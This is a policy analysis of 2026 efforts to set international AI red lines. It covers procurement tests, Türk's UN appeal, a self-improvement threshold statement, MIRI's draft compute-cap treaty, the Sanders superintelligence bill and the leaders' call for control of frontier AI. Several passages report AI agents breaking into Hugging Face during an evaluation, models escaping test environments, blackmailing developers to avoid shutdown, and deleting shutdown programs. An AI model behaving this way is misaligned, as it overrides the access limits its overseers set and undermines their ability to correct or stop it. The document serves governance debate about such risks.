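Participants broadly agreed that governments should harmonise their rules step by step rather than wait for an ambitious treaty. They suggested putting red lines into public procurement, financing agreements and industry-specific rules. Experts could also write model laws for countries to adapt.

Governments could use procurement to enforce a red line without any new law. Suppose that health ministries in five countries refuse to buy an AI model unless an independent laboratory has checked that it won't give instructions for making a nerve agent. If all five accept the same test, a developer has a good reason to pass it, because passing once lets it sell to all of them. But a ministry that refuses to buy a model cannot stop the developer from selling it to others or running it internally.

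There was strong consensus that independent tests should be compulsory before deployment. Under one proposal, governments would set the required level of safety and license private certifiers to check that models meet it, as certifiers already do for electrical goods. A developer whose model failed could lose its operating licence. Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, so governments would have to check the certifiers too.

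For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, several participants preferred to rely on existing treaties, because negotiating a new one might produce weaker rules. They hoped courts would apply the existing prohibitions to AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. A campaign group could ask a national court to rule that this duty includes regulating a chatbot that teaches novices to make a pathogen. If the court agreed, the government might have to act without signing a new treaty.

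This could take years, and the result would be uncertain. The convention has no court or inspectorate of its own, and courts in other countries could ignore the ruling. The method also works only where a suitable treaty exists. No weapons convention deals with AI that copies itself or deceives its developer, so there would still be no rule against the dangers most specific to AI.

The experts' preference for gradual change was in tension with the campaign's goal of an international agreement within 13 months. The two are compatible in principle, since a shared test can later become part of a treaty, but the experts did not expect governments to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

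### What India and Geneva produced

The organisers had suggested several routes to an agreement. In their FAQ, they proposed that governments endorse a first set of red lines at the February 2026 AI summit in India, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva define a fuller set in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would launch them.

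| Hoped-for step | Result |
|---|---|
| A UN scientific panel explains which red lines are clear and verifiable | A warning in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" |
| Governments endorse initial red lines in India | A voluntary declaration without red lines |
| The Geneva dialogue lists red lines in an outcome document | A summary of the discussion by the co-chairs |
| A UN resolution or ministerial statement starts the way to a treaty | In late September, campaigners were still asking governments to open negotiations |

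The panel's warning, quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, supports the case for limits but doesn't specify where to set them. The Indian declaration concentrated on access to AI, skills and economic development. The organisers mention in their account of the year that they held a workshop during the summit, but they don't claim that governments endorsed any red lines there. The forum had changed since Britain hosted the first meeting in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit, and because it wanted to spread the benefits of AI, it had little reason to use its influence to push for prohibitions.

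The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It was much larger than the forum in Seoul, but its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, was to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and facilitate open discussions, not to negotiate limits.

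UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that his four priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, IISD reported. The co-chairs' summary emphasised other subjects. Of the four areas of "emerging convergence" they saw, the first was AI's promise for development and the second was unequal access to computing power, data and skills, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A government that can't get enough computing power for its universities may care more about that shortage than about limits on models that only a few foreign companies can build.

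Human rights campaigners also had their own idea of a red line. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes a Geneva session, organised with the UN human rights office, on how to put red lines into practice. Participants wanted prohibitions or moratoriums where AI is fundamentally incompatible with human rights, and insisted on using the knowledge of affected communities. That approach leads more naturally to bans on surveillance or biased policing than to a limit on self-improving models, so people who supported "red lines" could want different rules.

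### Türk's appeal to a smaller group

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made the year's clearest official request for red lines. In *HRC63*, Türk (2026) told the Human Rights Council that countries hosting AI "and those involved in its supply chains" should "come together around agreed red lines". He also asked for independent verification.

Türk's request went to fewer governments than the Global Call did, those of countries that host frontier developers or belong to their supply chain. Twenty such countries could do more about frontier AI than 150 countries that have no part in building it. The host countries can regulate developers directly. The supply-chain countries include the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies make chipmaking machines and memory chips. They have no frontier developer as large as OpenAI, but they could make exports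 depend on compliance with an agreed limit.

Türk also came close to proposing a test when he said that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described this as the most concrete line in the speech. Investigators can confirm an escape, and by this standard the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were already too powerful. But whether a model escapes depends on the environment as well as the model. A company could comply by building a stronger environment, which would be welcome, but it could also comply by testing its models less. Türk also didn't specify what should happen to a model that is too powerful.

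In the same speech, he used firmer language about weapons, calling for the "urgent prohibition" of those that can kill without human involvement. Governments already had draft texts on such weapons but did not yet have an agreed draft of the red lines for frontier AI.

A week later Türk sent an open letter to countries and AI developers, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and said no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept". The Seoul pledge allows roughly that. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he wanted the countries that host frontier companies to make those companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights checks, and to verify what the models can do. A parliament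 could write each of these measures into law without first agreeing on a red line.

The letter's timing helped Türk, because two days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for outside evaluation of models and more cooperation between companies and between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Türk welcomed the proposal but insisted that governments must also regulate AI. His office can publish letters and put pressure on governments, but it can't make rules for them or for companies.

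### From many red lines to one threshold

On 24 September 2026, a year after the launch, CeSIA and The Future Society issued a much narrower statement with AI Safety Connect, a group that organises meetings on AI safety. The three groups asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They noted that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and asked governments to use those limits to establish "a common, independently verified threshold".

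| | Global Call, September 2025 | Self-improvement statement, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main term | "Red lines", with "shared thresholds" | "Threshold" |
| Danger | Many, with no specific line | AI that improves itself |
| How long the limit lasts | Permanently, by the FAQ's definition | Until self-improvement is safe |
| Who would check | Left to the FAQ | Independent auditors and an authority with enforcement powers |
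| Timing | Agreement by the end of 2026 | Open negotiations "now" |

"Until" makes this a conditional limit, so it isn't a red line in the strict sense. A company that wants to automate its research could accept the principle but dispute the evidence. The statement puts the burden of proof on the company, which would have to show an independent authority that its most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems it uses only internally. Covering internal systems is essential to limiting self-improvement, because a model could help build its successor for months before either one goes on sale.

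The statement also gives more detail on what each party should do. Governments would clarify who is liable for harm and prepare an international response to serious incidents, including ways to shut systems down. Auditors would choose the scope of their tests and publish the results without needing the company's permission. Companies would have to investigate serious incidents and report them publicly. A legislator could start work on most of these measures without waiting for an international agreement.

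But the campaigners still haven't said where the threshold should be. Companies' existing definitions use different measures and speeds, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. The critic's objection to the Global Call therefore still applies, though to one danger instead of ten.

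If developers expect governments to set the common threshold near the average of the companies' own limits, each has a reason to loosen its limit before the talks begin. Suppose three companies would stop when AI makes research two, three and four times as fast, respectively. The average is three, but if the third company changes its limit to ten, the average rises to five and the rule is looser for everyone. Governments could prevent this by using only definitions published before a certain date, or by starting from the strictest one.

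The narrower wording attracted fewer supporters, at least at first. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, none of them a frontier AI developer or a Nobel laureate. Only four days had passed, so the comparison with the Global Call's 300 names isn't quite fair. The campaigners may also have needed famous names less than before, because more than 27 heads of state and government had signed a call for human control of AI that same week. The campaigners could now ask those governments to open negotiations, and other governments to join them.

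## Draft AI treaties written in arms control language

When campaigners asked governments in September 2026 to negotiate a limit on self-improving AI, they left the negotiators to decide where the limit should be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, had already published a draft treaty with numerical limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles to stop anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It also discusses the older treaties or laws that each article resembles. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

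### Absolute bans with narrow definitions

The treaty phrase closest to a red line is in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, whose members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The ban is workable because it covers only germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine without asking for an exemption. People who draft AI red lines tend to copy the absolute wording without the narrow definition. The Beijing scientists' red line on cyberattacks, for example, makes no allowance for defenders who test their own networks.

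The absolute wording of the Biological Weapons Convention didn't guarantee compliance. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for well over a decade after joining.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also defines a weapon by its purpose. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A plastics factory may therefore keep many tonnes of phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, but an army may not fill even one shell with it.

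The convention's lists of chemicals, known as schedules, determine only what inspectors check. A new nerve agent is illegal as a weapon from the day somebody invents it, even if no schedule lists it. This matters because the lists change slowly. Governments first added chemicals to them in 2019, a year after the Novichok poisonings in Salisbury, England, and 22 years after the convention took effect.

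Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures*, requires each state to bind people and companies ("natural and legal persons") to the ban. It also requires each state to apply its criminal law to its own citizens abroad, so a chemist cannot escape the ban by moving to a country that never joined.

### A threshold that means a maximum

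In the Seoul pledge and the EU's AI Act, a developer that crosses a threshold takes on extra duties. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, "threshold" means a maximum, and adding safeguards would not make up for exceeding it. Article I, in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), obliges each side "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any underground weapon test above 150 kilotons. That is about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

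The 150-kiloton limit came from bargaining. In his memoir *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007) recalls that the delegations finished the text in about three weeks and printed it with a blank space for the figure. According to an American official's account that Timerbaev heard a decade later, the US military wanted 600 kilotons, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, then had President Richard Nixon insist on 150. This supports Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's argument that a limit can be useful even if the exact figure is arbitrary.

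The two governments agreed mainly for reasons other than the treaty's wording. Timerbaev writes that both had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads and had much less need for very large tests. They also wanted an agreement to strengthen détente, and Nixon's visit to Moscow gave them a deadline. They did not ratify the treaty until 1990, but both agreed to respect the limit in the meantime.

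### What the draft agreement would require

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. The council could later admit other countries. Other states would join the treaty as ordinary members. Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

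The main limits apply to computing power:

| Limit | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 operations | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 operations | No further training of an existing model may exceed it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 operations | Above it, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

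An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limits are designed to work together. By the paper's calculation, 16 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with an undeclared cluster could reach the lower threshold but would struggle to reach the upper one.

The draft uses "threshold" in two senses. The Strict Threshold is a maximum, like the one in the test ban, while the Monitored Threshold is the point at which a developer needs permission.

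The ceiling of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, and many models already exceeded the ceiling when the authors proposed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model. The authors cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made navies scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below current levels. Their draft is less strict, because companies could keep running their existing models.

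**Research.** Article VIII restricts the design of better AI chips and work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. For prohibited topics, it also covers funding, teaching and publishing. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The proposal estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this conceivable. But in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version, Scher (2025) called checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

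To verify compliance, member states would declare all their large chip clusters within 120 days. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would then help establish whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and use their own intelligence services to look for hidden data centres.

They could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote against it, but the draft requires every member of its Executive Council to agree, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The two countries' separate intelligence work is expected to fill part of this gap.

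**Consequences.** If the Council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions or require a state to give up AI hardware. Since the Council acts by consensus, either of its first two members could block a finding against itself. But Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate. The draft justifies such strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter, but many governments would dispute that interpretation if the threat were a training run.

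**Withdrawal and amendment.** The draft copies the usual "supreme interests" clause for leaving a treaty, but a departing state must give 12 months' notice, compared with six in the test ban treaty, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The state can still face military action after it leaves. The Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus, without the other members' consent. India or France might hesitate to join a treaty that the United States and China could rewrite without them.

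### Article IV beside its nuclear model

The authors cite the test ban as the main precedent for Article IV, which limits AI training.

| | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Draft agreement, Article IV |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Yield of an underground weapon test | Operations in a training run |
| Maximum | 150 kilotons | 10^24 operations |
| Duty below the maximum | Keep the number of tests to a minimum | Get approval for runs above 10^22 |
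| Peaceful activity | Left to a separate agreement | Covered, with exceptions for uses judged safe |
| How the number changes | The two states amend the treaty | A technical body changes it, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

The test ban and the draft impose similar duties. Under the test ban, each state promises to prohibit and prevent large tests and not to carry them out. Under the draft, each state promises to ban large training runs, not to conduct them, and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. In 1974 the promise not to carry out tests was nearly enough on its own, because only governments tested nuclear weapons. The promise to stop others would matter more in an AI treaty, because companies train most of the models.

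The nuclear negotiators had far more trouble with peaceful explosions than with weapons. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to create underground gas stores and to experiment with digging canals, and it wanted to continue. But Timerbaev explains that a peaceful explosion cannot be told apart from a military one, so a state could disguise a weapon test as a construction project. The two sides took a year and a half to agree on a second treaty, which set the same 150-kiloton limit for each peaceful explosion and let observers attend the largest projects.

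This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because an exception for peaceful purposes would cover almost every training run, and a model trained to design medicines may also learn to design poisons. The draft lets its technical body exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the Strict Threshold, so every company would have a reason to describe its next model as that kind of work.

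### How a fixed ceiling ages

A 150-kiloton bomb is as destructive now as it was in 1974, but a training run of 10^24 operations produces a better model every year because researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capability constant after t years, the ceiling would have to fall to 10^24 / 3^t:

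| Years after signing | Ceiling needed | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

After about 4.2 years, the ceiling would need to be 10^22, the level below which nobody has to report anything. A small company could then use chips it never had to declare to train, in a week, a model as capable as the largest the treaty allowed when governments signed it.

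The result depends heavily on the rate of progress. The estimate of a factor of three a year predates the AI agents that now do a growing share of AI research, so the true figure may well be higher. At a factor of ten a year, the ceiling would have to fall to 10^22 in two years. If the research ban slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the ceiling would take more than 11 years to fall that far. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing power by a factor of 7.2.

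The computing limit therefore depends on the research ban. The draft also allows its technical body to lower the limit. The body would test models from approved runs to see how much capability developers were getting from a given amount of computing power. If waiting would be dangerous, its director could change the limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need the Executive Council's approval.

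Suppose tests in the second year show that a run of 10^24 operations now achieves what once took 9 × 10^24. On 1 March the director lowers the ceiling to 1.1 × 10^23. If China refuses to approve the change, perhaps because its companies have planned larger runs, the ceiling goes back to 10^24 at the end of the month. The procedure is fast, but it results in the looser limit whenever the two powers disagree. A better rule might lower the ceiling automatically each year unless both agreed to keep it.

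Lowering the ceiling would also not affect models that already exist. The paper warns that governments need to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as new training. When the paper was written, existing models did not seem to need such controls. OpenAI has since rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyberattacks, and the draft's training limits would not stop companies from running it.

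### The US bill: a limit defined by traits

American legislators have proposed limiting what an AI system can do instead of how much computing power goes into it. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office. Individuals who broke the bans could face up to 20 years in prison.

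Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The bill would separately ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, gives the ability to subvert shutdown commands as an example.

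Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026). The wording strongly supports this objection. "Match or exceed" means a system need not outperform people at anything, and the summary doesn't specify whether it must match an average person or an expert. Today's leading models match most people at translation, programming, mathematics and many other tasks, which is arguably already a broad range. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by reserving "superintelligence" for AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

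The shutdown trait has a similar weakness, because nearly any capable model might be able to prevent its own shutdown if its user granted enough access. An agent with an administrator's password, for example, can delete the program that would switch it off. A workable test would have to specify the level of access and count how often the model resisted an order to stop.

Supporters of the bill could answer that today's systems are dangerous enough to restrict, and that the pause is meant to restrict them. The new regulator would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to repair a model instead of destroying it. That works for a trait like resisting shutdown, but a company cannot remove broad human-level ability without destroying the product. Casar seems to have moved towards a narrower target. In November he called a ban on recursive self-improvement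 a priority for the next Congress, according to the same Reason article.

Unlike a computing limit, a limit on traits doesn't become looser as training methods improve. But before training a model, a company can't reliably predict its traits, whereas it can calculate the computing power it will use. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a computing limit, although they would prefer to limit capabilities.

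The bill's timing helped it get attention, since Sanders cited the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill would get, but described the announcement as a sign that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. A single legislator can announce a very strict bill without anyone else's agreement, so its strictness is little evidence of what a government would accept.

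### How well the weapons model fits

Borrowing from arms control gives diplomats institutions they already know how to run. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses some 1,400 cameras, so a finance ministry could estimate what watching a few hundred data centres would cost. Diplomats can also cite older clauses to answer the common objection that governments could never accept such intrusion. Scher and colleagues write that precedent shows that governments can put a mechanism into practice but doesn't guarantee that it will work for AI.

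The comparison fails in several places, some of which Scher listed in his talk. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most AI. More powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and people do not yet agree that it is dangerous. The AI industry is also much larger than the industries that earlier treaties restricted. Scher compared a market of about $10 billion for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Comparing a market's sales with a company's total value exaggerates the difference, but he is right that much more money is at stake.

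The Chemical Weapons Convention's best drafting technique is to define weapons by purpose, so a chemist who intends no harm has no chemical weapon. This doesn't transfer well to AI either, because a developer who intends no harm could still lose control of a system. The draft treaty therefore presumes that anyone who trains a model above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors don't have to prove intent, but the rule could treat a hospital's oversized training run as an attempt to endanger humanity.

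Inspectors also need something to count. Warships and missiles are large, and each one is a weapon. Chips can be counted too, and Scher estimates that only about three factories make the central component of nearly all AI chips. But a chip isn't dangerous in itself, and the authors concede that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A trained model is a computer file that a thief can copy in hours, and inspectors can't be sure they have found every copy.

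A country that builds more nuclear weapons than its rival may gain an advantage, but a country that loses control of a superintelligence would be among the victims. Leaders who believed this would have a selfish reason to obey a treaty's limits on AI. The paper acknowledges that in mid-2025 the American and Chinese governments were not worried enough to agree to a halt, and better drafting would not have changed that.

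They therefore also sketch a gradual route. It would start with a joint declaration by the two countries, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later the two would notify each other of large training runs. Governments could accept these steps much more easily, since neither country would have to give up a model or admit an inspector. The proposal describes the promise on cyberattacks as building on a 2024 agreement "restricting AI control over nuclear weapons systems", which overstates the one sentence from Lima.

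### Reading AI into existing treaties

Several experts at the Athens Roundtable preferred applying existing weapons treaties to AI over negotiating new ones. This approach is easiest to test on the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it has a detailed text and an organisation that administers it.

If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent and the user makes some as a weapon, the user has committed a crime in any country that has written the Chemical Weapons Convention into its law. It is less clear whether the company that provides the chatbot has broken the law too. The convention forbids states to assist anyone "in any way" to do what it prohibits, and Article VII requires them to impose the same ban on companies. A company that knowingly sold a model for this purpose would be assisting. One that failed to block the answer probably would not be, although a government could pass a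 law that treats careless safeguards as assistance.

The chatbot itself is unlikely to count as a chemical weapon. The definition covers equipment "specifically designed" for direct use with chemical munitions. That might include software written to aim a gas shell, but not a general-purpose model.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can settle some questions of interpretation without amending it. In 2021 they voted, over Russia's objections, that the convention's exception for law enforcement does not allow police to spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system. They could similarly decide that "assist" includes releasing an AI model without testing whether it helps people make chemical weapons. This would take far less negotiation than a new treaty, but governments that voted against it might ignore it.

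The inspection system would be harder to adapt. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* argues that the convention relies on controlling toxic substances, their ingredients and the factories that make them, while AI moves some of the risk into algorithms and data. Inspectors have no authority to examine a model on a company's server.

The OPCW has begun to study the problem. In June 2025, it held a workshop with China in Shanghai on the opportunities and risks of AI (*Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management*, 2025). That November, Kiyaei and Roul, on behalf of civil society groups, urged the convention's members to take proactive measures against AI-driven threats (*Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025).

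In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) published a report on AI by a working group of its scientific advisers. The group considered what AI lets people do that was impossible before, how the organisation could use AI in its own work, and the "risks and indicators of misuse", according to an OPCW (2026) presentation. Like the schedules for chemicals, agreed indicators for AI could show national authorities what to look for without limiting the ban to listed items. The advisers can only make recommendations, so the OPCW's members would still have to decide whether companies must report these indicators and who would check.

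## The September 2026 leaders' call for control of frontier AI models

The call that heads of government signed in September 2026 is about 240 words long and contains no numbers, whereas MIRI's draft treaty has fifteen articles and several numerical limits. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the call on 21 September, at the start of the UN's annual gathering of leaders. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) does not use the term "red line".

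### Three requests

The call opens with AI's potential and its serious risks, then describes recent events in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. This presumably refers to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The firmest sentence, a little later, is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." Like the sentences that the Beijing scientists wrote, it has AI as its subject, so it obliges nobody in particular. "Remain" also implies that people have control now, although the leaders had just described systems escaping it.

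The leaders then make three requests:

| Addressee | Request | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Develop safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation | Which tests, what counts as failing, and what happens to a model that fails |
| Governments and regional organisations | Coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give all regions access to expertise | Which incidents are serious, and who receives the reports |
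| UN member states | "Explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states | Where the thresholds are, and who decides that a model has crossed one |

The signatories "call for" action but never write "we will". Their closest statement to a promise, "we must address these risks", includes no date or specific task. This makes the text weaker than the Seoul pledge, in which companies made commitments about their own conduct.

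The signatories ask companies to write protocols that include "mandatory" testing, but they don't name a statute, a regulator or a penalty. A company could meet this request by making tests compulsory for its own staff. The request to governments covers standards, transparency and access to expertise. It doesn't mention making tests compulsory, though a sympathetic reader could take "mandatory" as a hint to parliaments. In the EU, the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them, so the European signatories were asking for something they largely had.

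The term "pre-deployment" fits the incidents badly because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before anyone had deployed them. More testing could even create more opportunities for an escape unless companies also secure the computers they run the tests on. A good safety protocol would cover this security, but the leaders didn't ask for it.

The leaders were also less specific about dangers than the ministers in Seoul, who had named weapons, deception and self-replication. The leaders did not mention any of these, or AI that improves itself, which campaigners singled out in a statement three days later.

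### A threshold that starts a meeting

Only the third request mentions thresholds. Under it, the proposed institution should be able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting, but the request doesn't forbid developers to cross it or require them to stop, add safeguards or report anything afterwards. Before any such meeting, UN members would have to explore the idea, agree to create the institution, and settle on a threshold.

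Suppose the institution had existed in August 2026 and had adopted OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks as its threshold. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level. If suspicion were enough, states could have met in mid-August, more than two weeks before OpenAI released the model. If a confirmed rating were required, they would have had only two days between OpenAI's confirmation on 1 September and Astra's release on 3 September. Either way, the states could have discussed Astra and OpenAI could still have released it on schedule.

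The states would also have relied on OpenAI to announce the result, and a company that kept quiet might have crossed the threshold without outsiders noticing. The leaders want an institution that can "enable verification", which is weaker than "verify" and might mean only publishing a method for others to use.

A meeting can still be useful. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among members of the World Health Organization (WHO), rely partly on meetings. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO's director-general can then assemble a committee of experts, declare an emergency and issue recommendations, which states may ignore. In January 2020 the experts could not agree on whether the new coronavirus was an emergency. They met again a week later, and the WHO then declared one. The arrangement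 is slow and has no penalties, but unlike the leaders' call, it requires governments to report by a deadline and gives one person the authority to decide.

A drafter could add both, along with a reason for developers to care about the meeting:

> If a model takes over the institution's test network in more than one of twenty attempts, the developer's home state shall notify the institution within 24 hours. The director shall convene the member states within ten days. The home state shall ensure that the developer does not release the model until the states have met.

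This invented rule still isn't a red line, because the developer could release the model after the meeting. The rule would delay the release by only days, but the states would meet while they could still influence the release. It would also work only if the home state had joined, which for Astra is the United States.

### How "explore" became "binding"

AFP's story in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), reported that the leaders had "urged binding safety measures". The call does not use the word "binding", though it is a natural reading of "mandatory". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) said in its headline that leaders "seek" a UN-backed body, while its picture caption more accurately called the institution "possible".

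The Norwegian news agency NTB's summary, printed in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, changes who crosses the limits. It describes an institution that could summon states that cross them, much as a court calls in offenders. In the call itself, a model crosses the threshold, and all the states meet to discuss it. The country where the developer is based need not have broken any rule, because the call contains no rule for it to break.

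Stubb's own paraphrase was also firmer than the text. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), he encourages UN members to take steps so that the world has international bodies with these powers, leaving out the word "explore". As a co-author, he may want more than the text asks for, but the other leaders signed only the softer version.

### Five days in September

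Little is publicly known about who drafted the call. The best clue is an NTB interview with Støre from 16 September, published by Digi.no as *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Three heads of large American AI companies had just warned about developments in their own industry. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow down, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had admitted to losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. He was in close contact with foreign colleagues about a political response and planned to raise the matter at the UN the following week.

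The call appeared five days after that interview. Officials may have started work on it earlier, but the schedule favoured a short appeal that a leader could sign without consulting parliament. Without earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether "explore" replaced a stronger verb.

At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the call. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eight of the countries belong to the EU, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

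The call stayed open to other leaders, and reports differ on how many signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. Another count that week put the number of heads of state and government above 27, but the Norwegian broadcaster NRK still reported 23 leaders on 28 September.

The missing countries matter more than the exact number of signatories. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Most frontier developers are based in these countries.

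### Washington rejects a "globalist scheme"

In a speech to the General Assembly the day after the launch, President Donald Trump said the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, though he did not mention the call by name. This is according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua carried in Global Times. Trump said the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", but would also watch it closely and try to lead safely.

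A week later, on 29 September, Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

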